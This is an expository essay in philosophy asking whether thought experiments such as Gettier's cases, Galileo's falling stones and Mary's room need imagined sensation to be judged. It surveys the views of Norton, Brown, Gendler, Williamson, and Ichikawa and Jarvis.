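# Do Philosophical Thought Experiments Have to Be Felt to Be Judged? Text, Argument and Imagined Sensation

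## What does a thought experiment ask its reader to do?

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone works through to test a claim or clarify an idea. Physicists, mathematicians, economists and moral philosophers all use them. The Roman poet Lucretius used one to argue that space is infinite. He imagined a spear thrown at the supposed edge of space. If the spear flies through, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, whatever stopped it must take up space beyond the edge.

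Philosophy relies on thought experiments more than most subjects do. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. Her case is a standard challenge to physicalism, the view that the physical facts include or fix every fact there is. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Derek Parfit's teleporter destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and readers have to decide whether the traveller has survived.

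According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, people who carry out a thought experiment typically visualise a situation, let it run, see what happens and draw a conclusion. Thought experiments also seem, according to the entry, to require "a palpable element", an impression of seeing, hearing or feeling something. But many philosophical thought experiments are only a few lines of dry description, and it is far from obvious that readers have to imagine seeing or feeling anything to judge them.

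### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

By the early 1960s many English-speaking philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In the three-page article *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier (1963) set out two invented cases against this definition.

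In the better known of the two, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realise it. His belief is true and his evidence for it is strong, but he is right only by luck, because the coins in his own pocket make the belief true and all his evidence concerns the coins in Jones's. Gettier takes it to be clear that Smith does not know this.

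In Gettier's case, the scenario is the invented situation of the two applicants, the president's assurance, the coins and the surprise appointment. The verdict is the judgement about the scenario that the author invites the reader to make, that Smith has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Gettier concludes from this verdict that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. The text differs from the scenario, since several texts can set up the same scenario and every text leaves much of its scenario unspecified. Saint-Germier points out in *Getting Gettier Straight* that the text leaves open whether Smith has dark hair, blond hair or none.

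Gettier relies on two assumptions that are not part of the story. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones's prospects. The other is that a person who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing the second as well. A reader who rejects the assumption about deduction can follow the whole story and still deny that the belief Smith deduces is justified, which is half of the verdict. Picturing Smith more vividly would not settle that disagreement, because it concerns justification in general.

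### Coherence, validity and illumination

A thought experiment is coherent if a reader can fill in its scenario without contradiction and still have the case its author needs. Suppose someone rewrote Gettier's story so that Smith knows Jones will get the job, but Smith gets it instead. Nobody can know a falsehood, so no extra detail could make the story coherent.

Added details can also leave a scenario consistent but stop it from being the case its author needs. Saint-Germier uses a story similar to Gettier's, in which Smith wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford, infers that someone in the office owns one, and turns out to be right because Brown does. If Smith also took LSD that morning and remembers having had false memories under its influence before, Smith loses the justification. If instead Brown, who never lies, has told Smith about owning a Ford, Smith has knowledge. Gettier's own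 text leaves similar additions open. It is still coherent, because at least one consistent way of filling it in, and surely the most natural one, gives justified true belief without knowledge.

An argument from a thought experiment is valid if its conclusion follows from the verdict and the other premises. Gettier's conclusion follows, because one possible case of justified true belief without knowledge is enough to refute a definition on which the two always go together. Philosophers disagree about how best to reconstruct his argument as explicit premises and a conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* discusses six proposals.

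If the scenario and the verdict stay the same but the conclusion becomes that knowledge does not require justification, the thought experiment is still coherent but no longer valid. Smith is justified, so the case doesn't support that conclusion. The rewritten story in which Smith knows a falsehood has the opposite problem. A verdict of justified true belief without knowledge would still refute the definition, but the story describes no possible situation. Lucretius's spear also fails on validity. At most it shows that space has no edge, and something without an edge can still be finite, as the length of a circle is.

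Illumination is an improvement in a reader's understanding, and a thought experiment can provide it without proving anything. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel, in the New Statesman's *Thought experiment 3 the Gettier problem* (2024), credits Gettier with revealing "a richness to our conception of knowledge" that nobody had expected. Philosophers have since looked for what turns justified true belief into knowledge, but no candidate has won general agreement. Unlike validity, illumination depends on the reader. A reader who insists that Smith does know, and so rejects the argument, may still come away with a sharper sense of the difference between being right and being right by accident, while another who settled that question years ago will find the argument valid but learn nothing from it.

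### Imagining, supposing and conceiving

The word "imagine" covers several activities. Amy Kind, in *Why We Need Imagination*, distinguishes them using the example of two escaped dogs. Propositional imagination is imagining that something is the case, for instance that the dogs have wriggled out under the back gate and gone to the park. It may or may not come with a mental image, though some philosophers doubt that it can occur without one. Mental imagery is an experience like seeing, hearing or touching something that is not there, such as the dogs' guilty faces, their barks or the feel of their fur. Most people use it routinely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* opens with questions that tend to provoke it, such as what shape a beagle's ears are and how many windows one's bedroom has.

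Imagining from the inside is imagining having the experiences of someone in the scenario. Salis (2014), in *Imagination*, gives the example of swimming in the ocean. One can imagine the cold of the water, the taste of salt and the pull of the current. One can also imagine the swim from the outside, picturing oneself in the water as if watching another swimmer.

These distinctions matter even for Gettier's simple story. A mental image alone often doesn't determine what someone is imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives the example of imagining a suitcase in a living room, where the mental picture is the same whether or not a cat is hidden behind the suitcase. Similarly, a picture of two men in a waiting room with coins in their pockets looks the same whether or not Smith's belief is justified, so the reader has to learn that from the words.

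Imagining the case from the inside does no better here. Everything would seem the same to Smith if Jones really were about to get the job, and Smith would feel just as confident. The verdict depends on facts Smith is unaware of, so a reader who only imagined being Smith would miss them.

Other versions of the case change everything a reader might picture, yet most people reach the same verdict. In one, someone mistakes a large dog for a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field, which is true because a real one is grazing behind the dog. In another, by the eighth-century Buddhist writer Dharmottara, an observer mistakes a swarm of insects for smoke and correctly infers that there is a fire, which has not yet begun to smoke. This is decent evidence that the verdict does not depend on the visible details, though it does not show that readers judge the case without picturing it.

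Supposing means taking a claim as given to see what follows from it. Kind argues that it differs from imagining because it takes no skill and meets no resistance. One can suppose that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker is the smallest prime number, but imagining it is much harder. Training might make someone better at imagining, but it is hard to see what practice at supposing would consist of.

Conceiving of a situation means working out whether it makes sense and what a rational thinker would accept about it. This already involves treating the situation as possible in some sense, whereas a person can suppose something while staying neutral on whether it is possible. Philosophers draw these distinctions differently. David Hume used "conceive" and "imagine" interchangeably, and some recent philosophers count supposing as a kind of imagining.

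A reader of Gettier's story seems to suppose or imagine that Smith has ten coins, and then to conceive of the case by checking that it is consistent and asking whether "knows" applies to Smith.

The classic example of understanding without picturing is in the sixth of Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy*, from 1641. When Descartes thinks of a triangle, he both understands that it has three sides and pictures them. He understands a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, just as easily, but he cannot picture the thousand sides. He may form some confused image out of habit, but it would be no different from his image of a figure with ten thousand sides, so it cannot help him find out what sets a chiliagon apart. Understanding is enough to tell the two figures apart, since anyone can work out from the number of sides that each corner of a regular chiliagon measures 179.64 degrees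 and each corner of a regular ten-thousand-sided figure 179.964. Descartes can both understand and picture a pentagon, but picturing it takes a "special effort of mind" that understanding it does not.

The example of the chiliagon, a thousand-sided polygon, shows that we can understand a thing and reason about it correctly without a usable image. Descartes took this as a contrast between understanding and imagination. The philosopher Stephen Yablo replies that we can imagine a chiliagon perfectly well, only without forming a mental image of it. On either account, the reasoning doesn't need the image. But the chiliagon is an unusually favourable case, because its properties follow from its definition. Colours, sounds, tastes and pain may be different, and Descartes himself says that he perceives these much better by the senses.

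### Three claims about imagined sensation

Imagined sensation includes mental imagery in any of the senses and the felt side of imagining from the inside. Someone who says that readers can do without it may be making any of three claims:

- The understanding claim: a reader can understand the scenario without imagined sensation.
- The verdict claim: a reader can reach a justified verdict without it.
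- The insight claim: a reader can gain all the insight on offer without it.

All three seem true of Gettier's case. The verdict does not concern how anything looks or feels, and the lesson about luck is easy to put into words.

In other cases, the verdict claim may hold while the insight claim fails. In a story by Judith Thomson, music lovers connect your body to an unconscious violinist while you sleep, without your consent, and he will die unless you stay attached for nine months. Thomson concludes that you may disconnect yourself. A reader can reach that verdict from the bare facts about consent, time and what is at stake. It is much less clear whether the reader has also grasped what those nine months would be like.

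Mary's story raises a doubt at an earlier step. Anyone can follow the plot without picturing red, but philosophers disagree about whether a reader who has no idea what seeing red is like can justifiably say that Mary learns something when she first sees it.

The insight a thought experiment offers normally includes a justified verdict, and nobody can justify a verdict on a scenario they do not understand. Evidence that people cannot understand a story without imagined sensation would therefore count against all three claims for that story, while evidence that they miss some of its insight would count against only the claim about insight.

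All three claims deny that imagined sensation is necessary, but they allow that it can help, even a great deal. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin asked how a chain would move when draped over two frictionless slopes. If we picture extra links joining the chain's ends below the slopes, it becomes obvious that the chain stays where it is. The picture helps a great deal, but the reason can be given in a sentence. If the chain moved, it would be a perpetual motion machine. Finding many readers who use imagery to judge a case would not show that imagery is necessary, because a single reader who forms no images and judges the case well, for good reasons, would refute that claim. This is why philosophers have taken an interest in aphantasia, the lifelong or acquired inability to form voluntary mental images.

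Inventing a thought experiment is also a different task from judging one. Gettier may have thought of the ten coins by picturing a man rummaging in his pocket or in some other way, but this makes his argument no better or worse. Some philosophers think imagination only supplies ideas, which other abilities then assess. Timothy Williamson disagrees. He describes imagining as having "the basic function of providing a means to knowledge", a remark that opens the discussion in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*. Everyday cases give his view some support, since people do seem to find out whether a suitcase will fit in an overhead locker by imagining it there. But they are learning about shapes and sizes, whereas Gettier's verdict is about whether someone has knowledge.

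Calling a thought experiment a textual object means that everything needed to judge it is on the page or follows from the page together with ordinary knowledge. Readers rely heavily on that knowledge. Gettier never says that Smith is sober, that company presidents usually know whom they will hire, or that coins tend to stay in a pocket for ten minutes, but readers assume all of it. Saint-Germier argues that they do so by default, through the habits of interpretation they bring to any text, and need no training in the theory of knowledge to rule out odd additions such as LSD. If so, a reader can get much more from a text than its literal content without picturing any of it.

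The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thought experiments contains a rival idea, that a scenario, once imagined, can develop on its own and yield results that conflict with the narrative that introduced it. Much also depends on what counts as ordinary knowledge. Most readers know what red looks like. If they may draw on that knowledge, a reader could need to have seen red to judge Mary's story but not need to imagine red while reading it.

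## Can the story be replaced by an argument?

A reader who judges Gettier's case relies on what the text implies and on some general knowledge, both of which could be listed as premises. The philosopher of science John D. Norton thinks something similar holds for every thought experiment in science. In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), he calls them "merely picturesque argumentation". On his view, the vivid details may help to persuade people, but they add no support for the conclusion beyond what the bare argument provides.

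Norton asks how imagining a falling stone can teach anyone about stones, since it involves no new observation. He is an empiricist, so he thinks all our knowledge of nature comes from experience. He concludes that the knowledge must already be in the premises, some of them unstated, and that thinking can only rearrange it. The rearranging must preserve truth or at least make the conclusion probable, and the only way he knows to do that is by deductive or inductive argument.

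Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, divides this view into two claims:

- The reconstruction claim: we can rewrite any thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and we should believe its result only as far as that argument justifies it.
- The conduct claim: a person who works through a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, perhaps an abbreviated one with unstated premises.

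A single thought experiment that nobody could rewrite as an argument would refute the reconstruction claim. Norton has rewritten many from physics, including some that critics had offered as impossible to rewrite. One of his examples is Einstein's spinning disc. According to special relativity, a moving rod shrinks along its direction of motion, so more measuring rods fit around the rim, while rods placed along a radius keep their length. Someone measuring the disc would find a circumference of more than π times the diameter, so its geometry is not Euclidean. Norton's numbered argument differs little from the story.

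The conduct claim is partly psychological, and Norton admits that a cautious philosopher might wait for the psychologists. He accepts it anyway, because it would be a strange coincidence if some other mental power could establish exactly what argument can and nothing more. If a clairvoyant's revelations never went beyond what was in our old school yearbook, we would suspect that the clairvoyant had read it. This is suggestive, but two different methods can give the same answers, as when one child works out seven plus five on her fingers and another has memorised the answer.

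### Thought experiments that go wrong

Norton's other main reason is that we can use thought experiments reliably even though they can err. Some of them contradict each other. Long before Lucretius and his spear, the Greek philosopher Archytas asked whether he could stretch out his hand or his stick at the edge of the universe, and found it absurd that he could not. Aristotle, by contrast, argued that the universe cannot be infinite, because it turns. In an infinite universe, a line running endlessly out from the centre would turn with it and sweep across a second endless line. The two lines are parallel at 0 degrees, but they cross at 20 degrees, at 10 degrees and at every smaller angle above zero. So there is no first position at which they cross, and Aristotle thought this impossible. That last step is weak, because there is also no smallest number greater than zero, and we don't consider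 that impossible.

In another of Norton's examples, we cut a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that it fits exactly. The plate floats in empty space and the rod glides towards it at an angle, staying parallel to the slot. For someone on the plate, the rod is moving, so it shrinks and passes through easily. For someone on the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot shrinks and the rod cannot pass. These results cannot both be right, which can mislead us into thinking that moving things do not really shrink.

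That conclusion is wrong. Norton finds the mistake by writing out the premises. One of them is that the situation is the same from both points of view except that the rod and the slot swap roles. This is false, because if the rod and slot are parallel for someone on the plate, relativity implies that they are not parallel for someone on the rod. The tilt lets the longer rod slip through the shorter slot.

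If thought experiments can mislead us this badly, there must be some mark that distinguishes the good ones. Norton argues that this mark must be in the text, not in something external such as Einstein's name on the title page, because we should be able to recognise a good thought experiment by "merely reading its text". The mark cannot depend on every detail of the text, since Newton's thought experiment about a spinning bucket of water works equally well with a wooden or a leather bucket. A good thought experiment must therefore have a fixed structure and some details we can change. Logicians distinguish the form of an argument from its content in the same way, so Norton concludes that any thought experiment we can rely on is an argument or can be rewritten as one.

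Being able to picture a result clearly is not a good reason to trust it. Norton imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which powers the motor in return, while a shiny brass meter shows surplus electricity. The scene is easy to picture, but the machine is impossible. The example leaves open whether picturing a scene sometimes helps a reader see that a particular premise is true.

### Galileo's two stones

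The most disputed example is Galileo's argument against Aristotle's view that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. Galileo imagines a large stone that falls with eight degrees of speed and a smaller one that falls with four, and asks what happens if we tie them together. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, gives a reconstruction that he credits to the philosopher James Robert Brown. Slightly reworded, it runs:

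1. Bodies fall through a given medium at speeds proportional to their weights. (Aristotle's principle, which Galileo assumes in order to refute it)
2. If a large stone falls with eight degrees of speed, a stone of half its weight falls with four.
3. If we tie a slower stone to a faster one, the slower one holds the faster one back and the faster one speeds the slower one up.
4. So the tied stones fall with less than eight degrees of speed. (from 2 and 3)
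5. The tied stones weigh more than the large stone alone.
6. So the tied stones fall with more than eight degrees of speed. (from 1, 2 and 5)
7. The same pair of stones cannot fall both slower and faster than eight degrees.
8. So Aristotle's principle is false.

By Aristotle's principle, the pair should fall with twelve degrees of speed, because it weighs one and a half times as much as the large stone, but by the premise about tied stones, its speed should be between four and eight. The exact numbers do not matter, and Picha gives a version that mentions only a heavier and a lighter body.

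Anyone can check line by line that the contradiction follows, without picturing a stone. But the contradiction shows only that the premises cannot all be true. Someone could keep Aristotle's principle by rejecting the premise that the slower stone holds the faster one back, or the premise that the pair weighs more. Readers reject Aristotle's principle instead, and it is not obvious what justifies that choice.

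### Seeing a law of nature

Brown thinks that Galileo did more than refute Aristotle's principle. He writes that Galileo "showed that all bodies fall at the same speed" (quoted in Schrenk 2004, *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*). This does not follow from the falsity of the principle, since the speed of a falling body might depend on its shape or material. Yet many readers draw that conclusion without hesitation.

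Brown's explanation is that we sometimes see laws of nature directly. On his view, the laws are relations between abstract entities that exist independently of physical things, much as Plato thought ideal forms do. Most thought experiments do not reveal these laws, but a few, which Brown calls Platonic, refute one theory and establish a better one at the same time. He thinks these let the mind perceive a law, and that no list of premises captures this perception.

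Norton replies that the step needs only one more premise, that the speed of a falling body depends only on its weight. Given that premise, if speed increased with weight anywhere on the scale, we could get Galileo's contradiction again by tying together two suitable bodies. So speed never increases with weight, and all bodies fall alike. He adds that the extra premise is not in Galileo's story. It would suit fall in a vacuum, but Galileo is discussing bodies that fall through a medium, and in air a hammer falls faster than a feather. According to Norton, readers leap to the law because they have already learned it from their teachers.

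The rod-and-slot thought experiment is a further problem for Brown, because it also seems to destroy one theory and put another in its place, but the replacement is false. Brown answers that eyesight sometimes misleads us too, and that people rightly trusted their eyes long before anyone understood how vision works. But we know a good deal about when our eyes fail. For example, we see less well in dim light and judge depth poorly with one eye covered. Norton points out that we know nothing comparable about perceiving laws, so Brown cannot tell us when to trust such perceptions.

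### The Aristotelian's ways out

Tamar Szabó Gendler objects to an earlier step, the decision to blame Aristotle's principle for the contradiction. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), she argues that reasoning about particular things in an imagined situation can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information cannot.

As Picha reports her objection, an Aristotelian who faces only a general argument about bodies and weights can escape the contradiction by adopting any of four proposals:

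- No physical fact settles how fast two connected bodies fall.
- No physical fact settles how much two connected bodies weigh.
- Weight and speed average out when two bodies are merely tied together, and add up when the two have become a single body.
- The weight and speed of connected bodies depend on how firmly they are connected.

The proposal about averaging is consistent, though it may sound silly. Suppose the large stone weighs two units and the small one weighs one. Tied together, they would weigh one and a half units and fall with six degrees of speed. Fused into one stone, they would weigh three units and fall with twelve. All these figures fit Aristotle's principle.

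Nobody who imagines Galileo's stones takes such proposals seriously. Gendler thinks that the general argument needs extra premises to exclude them. One is that physical facts determine the weight and speed of any body, connected or not. Another is that physical facts do not determine whether something is one body or two. These premises are debatable metaphysics, and Galileo's readers never have to consider them. So, for Gendler, the story rules out proposals that the argument alone does not.

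Norton agrees that a contradiction does not establish which premise to drop, but he denies that we can trust a story to identify it. In the story of the rod and slot, it is almost irresistible to blame the shrinking, but the false premise is somewhere else. Gendler describes a reader who asks herself what she would say or expect in the imagined situation and then finds out. Norton asks how anyone can tell when this has gone well.

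He also thinks she underrates argument. Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. If it is, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. This short argument made mathematicians give up the idea that every property defines a set, without anyone having to imagine a scene.

Picha defends Norton differently. He thinks the escapes look attractive only because Gendler's general premises are so bare. We learned as children that a slower body holds back a faster one, by holding hands with slower runners rather than by deducing it from metaphysics. We learned that two things together weigh more than either one by handling weights. A general argument can draw on this experience as easily as a story can.

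This seems right about the escapes. Weighing the tied stones on a kitchen scale would refute the claim that they weigh one and a half units, however we phrase the argument. But if Picha is right, a reader's confidence in the premises comes from past experience. That leaves open whether the reader must imagine the tug of the slower runner's hand or need only remember that slow runners hold fast ones back. Gendler later argued, in 2004, that quasi-sensory images can help to justify beliefs of this kind.

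Someone can also accept every line of the reconstruction and still doubt that it counts against Aristotle. Strohminger, in *Two ways of imagining Galileo's experiment*, argues that the usual reading targets a principle that is implausibly generous about what counts as a body, presumably one on which two stones and a piece of string make a third body. She proposes a stricter principle as the target instead. The argument's validity does not settle which principle Galileo should have been attacking.

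### What counts as an argument?

Norton uses the word "argument" much more broadly than logic textbooks, which define an argument as a set of statements consisting of premises and a conclusion. The textbook definition would make his view look too narrow, because some thought experiments rely on diagrams or imagined arrangements of objects, which are not statements. Norton allows diagrams as premises and inferences that nobody spells out. For him, anything counts as an argument if some logic can assess it by its form, even a logic that nobody has invented yet.

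Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, sees a "threat of triviality" in the claim that thought experiments are arguments. Logicians may eventually find a logic for every kind of inference. Every inference would then be an argument by definition, so it would be no discovery that thought experiments are too.

Norton uses "argument" broadly enough to cover reasoning with mental models. Some psychologists think that when we are told that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right of it, we represent the three objects in a row and read off that the fork is to the left of the knife. Norton replies that the row is a template with three slots, which we can fill with any objects, and that using such a template is already using a logic. On this usage, a reader who gets an answer by inspecting a mental picture of the table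 is arguing. Norton's view, taken this broadly, therefore cannot show that readers do without pictures.

He does make a narrower, non-trivial bet that the familiar deductive and inductive logics will be enough, since logicians have had plenty of time to notice any others that scientists were using. A thought experiment that worked but fitted none of the familiar logics would prove him wrong.

Stuart's main objection comes from Norton's own theory of induction. If one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius, we can infer that all pure samples do, but if one sample of wax melts at 91 degrees, we cannot infer that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, so Norton holds that form cannot make an inductive argument good. The inference about bismuth is good because of a fact in chemistry, that pure samples of an element share a melting point.

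The same applies to thought experiments that generalise. Einstein imagined an observer in a closed chest who cannot tell whether the chest is standing on the earth or accelerating through empty space. He generalised from what this observer would notice to all physical phenomena, which is reasonable only if the observer's case is typical. A reader cannot tell from the form of the text whether it is. Stuart proposes keeping Norton's view as an account of how we interpret thought experiments, and explaining in other ways how people create and perform them.

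### Gettier's argument in symbols

Norton writes about science, though he expects his account to apply elsewhere. In philosophy, much of the debate concerns Timothy Williamson's formal version of Gettier's argument. Let S(x, p) mean that a person x stands to a claim p as Smith, in Gettier's text, stands to the claim that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Let N(x, p) mean that x has a justified true belief in p but does not know it. With these abbreviations, the argument is:

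1. ◇∃x∃p S(x, p)
2. ∃x∃p S(x, p) □→ ∀x∀p [S(x, p) → N(x, p)]
3. So ◇∃x∃p N(x, p)

The diamond means "it is possible that", and the box with an arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". The possibility premise is that someone could be in Smith's position. The counterfactual premise is that if someone were in that position, anyone in it would have a justified true belief that is not knowledge. The conclusion is that someone could have a justified true belief that is not knowledge, which contradicts the definition Gettier was attacking.

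The argument is valid. Philosophers usually judge what would have happened if someone had been in Smith's position by looking at the possible situations where someone is in that position and that otherwise differ least from the actual one. By the counterfactual premise, everyone in Smith's position in those situations has justified true belief without knowledge. Since at least one person there is in Smith's position, it is possible for someone to have justified true belief without knowledge.

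A reader can check that the argument is valid without having any opinion about knowledge. If we replaced "has a justified true belief that is not knowledge" with "is left-handed" throughout, the argument would still be valid. The counterfactual premise would be absurd, since nothing about Smith's position makes people left-handed, but checking validity would not reveal that. Someone still has to judge whether the premise is true, and Gettier's verdict is part of that premise.

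Williamson thinks that we judge Gettier's case with an everyday ability, the one we constantly use to judge what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who sees a bush stop a rock rolling down a slope, for example, may claim that the rock would otherwise have ended in the lake. They imagine the slope without the bush, keep everything else as close to reality as they can, and work out what would follow from what they can see of the slope and their sense of how things move. Williamson sees no good reason to think that judging Gettier's case takes a different ability or a special faculty of philosophical intuition.

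Williamson also suggests that our sense of how rocks roll may be less like a set of statements than a mental mechanism that we can run but cannot put into words. Norton would probably call this mechanism a tacit premise, or perhaps a template. If running it counts as arguing, Norton and Williamson hardly disagree.

### Unintended ways of filling in the story

Williamson rejects the seemingly simpler claim that, necessarily, anyone in Smith's position has a justified true belief that is not knowledge. His reason is that no story is complete, and some ways of filling in the details spoil the example, as the LSD did in Saint-Germier's version.

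Ichikawa and Jarvis (2007), in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction*, illustrate the difficulty with a story of their own. Joe has a meeting with Mr Pumbleton at 10:30. He looks at a clock that reads 10:15 and concludes that he has fifteen minutes until Mr Pumbleton expects him. The clock is fifteen minutes slow, so it is already 10:30. But Mr Pumbleton's secretary has made a mistake, and Mr Pumbleton expects Joe at 10:45, so Joe's conclusion is true but he doesn't know that it is.

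Suppose dozens of other clocks hang on the wall, all showing different times, and Joe ignores them. Then his belief is not justified. Or suppose Joe knows that Mr Pumbleton is watching him on closed-circuit television and will correctly predict that he needs fifteen minutes to reach the office. Then he has knowledge after all. Both additions are consistent with every sentence of the story.

Williamson's counterfactual premise avoids this problem as long as the nearest situations that fit the text are ordinary ones. But suppose that, unknown to anyone, some real person fits the text in one of the unintended ways. The nearest situation is then the actual one, and the premise is false. Students who heard Joe's story and concluded that knowledge is more than justified true belief would have reached a true conclusion from a false premise, so their own belief would be a Gettier case. Ichikawa and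 Jarvis find it unacceptable that a stranger could make a good thought experiment defective in this way. Williamson accepts that it would be defective, but thinks such accidents are easy to repair.

In the blog post *Counterfactuals and Intuitions*, Richard Y (2005) suggests a repair that requires only that the counterfactual could be true, not that it is true in the actual world. This is enough because a single possible counterexample, however remote, refutes the definition. *Counterfactuals vs. Conceivability as a Guide to Modal Knowledge* makes a related argument about possibility in general. To find out whether something is possible, we can invent any scenario that suits the purpose, however unrealistic, and test whether it is coherent.

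Ichikawa and Jarvis prefer to change what the reader is judging. A story contains more than the sentences used to tell it. In theirs, a professor tells Joe's tale to a class. They never write that the professor is not a wizard, but anyone who knows how fiction works takes this to be true in the story. In the same way, it is true in Joe's story that the wall is not full of clocks that disagree. The reader takes everything that is true in the story together, as a single way for things to be, and reasons as follows:

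1. Things could be like that.
2. Necessarily, if things are like that, someone has a justified true belief that is not knowledge.
3. So someone could have a justified true belief that is not knowledge.

This argument is also valid, and a person who fits the text in an unintended way doesn't undermine it, because that person does not fit the story. Readers need experience of fiction to work out what the story is, but Ichikawa and Jarvis compare this to needing English to follow a proof. The experience leads readers to the right claim but is not evidence for it. A student who was very bad at reading fiction but happened to guess the intended story could reason just as well.

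There is still a worry about the possibility premise, because endlessly many things are true in Joe's story and no reader has checked that they are all possible together. Ichikawa and Jarvis reply that if some detail we took for granted turned out to clash with the rest, we would conclude that it was not true in the story.

Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and Thought Experiment*, is more sceptical about what fiction contributes. If understanding a story uses only our general abilities, those abilities would often be enough without the fiction. If fiction contributes something of its own, the result may be incoherent. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Incoherence is hardly a serious danger for a story as short and ordinary as Joe's, but it may be for stranger ones.

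### Where the verdict comes from

Williamson's argument and Ichikawa and Jarvis's differ in their second premise, but both need the judgement that the person in the story does not know. A reader who thinks Joe does know he has fifteen minutes can agree that both arguments are valid and still reject them. Rewriting the premise more carefully will not change that reader's mind.

It is doubtful that Williamson has explained this judgement. *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), a handout from a Harvard seminar, contrasts two claims. One is that if you had looked out of the window a moment ago, you would have seen a blue jay. The other is that if you had been in Smith's position, you would have had a justified true belief that was not knowledge. We may use the same ability to judge both, but the claim about Smith also requires a grasp of what knowledge is. Someone who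 doubts that we can know anything about God will not be reassured that we are good at judging what would have happened, because claims about what God would have done are just as doubtful.

The handout also points out that we judge real cases as well as imagined ones. Suppose Joe's morning really happened, and a colleague of Mr Pumbleton's pieced together the facts about the slow clock and the secretary's mistake. She would not have to imagine anything or ask what would have been the case. She would still have to decide whether Joe knew he had fifteen minutes, and she could not get the answer from the formal argument, because the argument takes that answer as a premise.

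## Must a reader picture the scene, or only think that it is so?

If a formal argument takes the verdict as a premise, the reader has to get the verdict from somewhere else. A common view is that readers get it by picturing the scenario and seeing what happens. Murphy (2020), in *Towards a Pluralist Account of the Imagination in Science*, quotes two philosophers of science who hold this view. James Robert Brown writes that "we typically 'see' something happening in a thought experiment", and David Gooding writes that "the ability to visualize is necessary to most if not all thought experiments".

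Brown describes what usually happens, which could be true even if nobody needed the picture. Gooding makes the stronger claim that most thought experiments require a picture. Neither remark fits Gettier's case well, since no picture of Smith shows whether his belief is justified.

Other philosophers appeal to mental models like the row of fork, plate and knife, which a person can inspect and change. Nenad Miščević thinks that the reader builds a quasi-spatial picture of the scenario. Nancy Nersessian allows models that are more abstract than pictures. Salis and Frigg report her example of getting a sofa through a doorway in *Capturing the Scientific Imagination*. She thinks most people imagine turning something roughly sofa-shaped inside a doorway-shaped frame. Unlike a sentence about the sofa, which is true or false, a model of it is more or less accurate. Nor does a model have to look like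 the thing it represents. Nersessian suggests that a circle resting on a square could represent a cat on a plane, since the circle is on the square just as the cat is on the plane.

People seem to use something like a moving image for some spatial tasks. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of pictures of three-dimensional objects and asked whether both pictures showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose linearly with the difference in angle, and they reported turning one object in their minds until it matched the other. The experiment does not show that people use such an image to decide whether someone has knowledge or has done wrong.

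### Four elephants in a room

Tamar Szabó Gendler gives the most careful defence of imagery. She had already argued that Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones does something that a bare argument cannot, and *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (Gendler 2004) explains how this could happen. Some imagined situations produce quasi-sensory impressions, which can lead to new beliefs about the natural world in much the way that observation does. The process can go wrong, but she thinks that in some contexts it is reliable enough to justify the belief.

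One of her examples is the question of whether four elephants would fit comfortably in a certain room. Presumably you picture the room, get some sense of its size, then picture four elephants on the same scale and try to fit them inside. This gives you an opinion you probably didn't have before about how many elephants the room would hold, and you did not deduce it from measurements.

Someone else could answer by arithmetic. Suppose the room is eight metres by six, and an elephant takes up six metres by two. Four elephants side by side would then fill the floor exactly, so they would fit, but not comfortably. We can therefore replace the picture with an argument, as Norton says we always can. But the person who pictured the elephants may not have been carrying out that argument, because they may have no idea how many metres long an elephant is.

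Norton also asks how we can tell when to trust such a method. For elephants and sofas there is a decent answer, because people have moved a lot of furniture and have often found out whether it fitted where they imagined it would. We cannot check verdicts about morality or knowledge in this way. Gendler's argument is therefore strongest for thought experiments about shapes, sizes and movements, and her own claim is about contingent features of the natural world. Even for these, measuring usually works better. Wiltsher, in *The value of epistemic imagining*, is increasingly sympathetic to the more general view that there are better ways to gain whatever knowledge or understanding we pursue by imagining.

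### Galileo's frictionless cavity

Fiora Salis and Roman Frigg think that thought experiments require imagination but not imagery. Their main example is another of Galileo's thought experiments, about whether it takes a force to keep something moving at a constant velocity.

Galileo imagines a ball released at the top of one side of a U-shaped cavity. With no friction or air resistance, it rolls down and up the other side to exactly the height it started from. If we bend the far side so that it slopes more gently but is still as high, the ball rolls further but still reaches its original height. The same thing happens each time we bend the far side a little more. If we finally make it horizontal, the ball can never regain its original height, so it keeps rolling for ever. Galileo concludes that no force is necessary to keep it moving.

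Salis and Frigg argue that imagery is not sufficient for this thought experiment. We can picture a cavity and a ball, but nothing in the image represents the absence of friction or air resistance. The smooth cavity and a slightly rough one would look the same. We also need the concept of a force, which we get from a theory.

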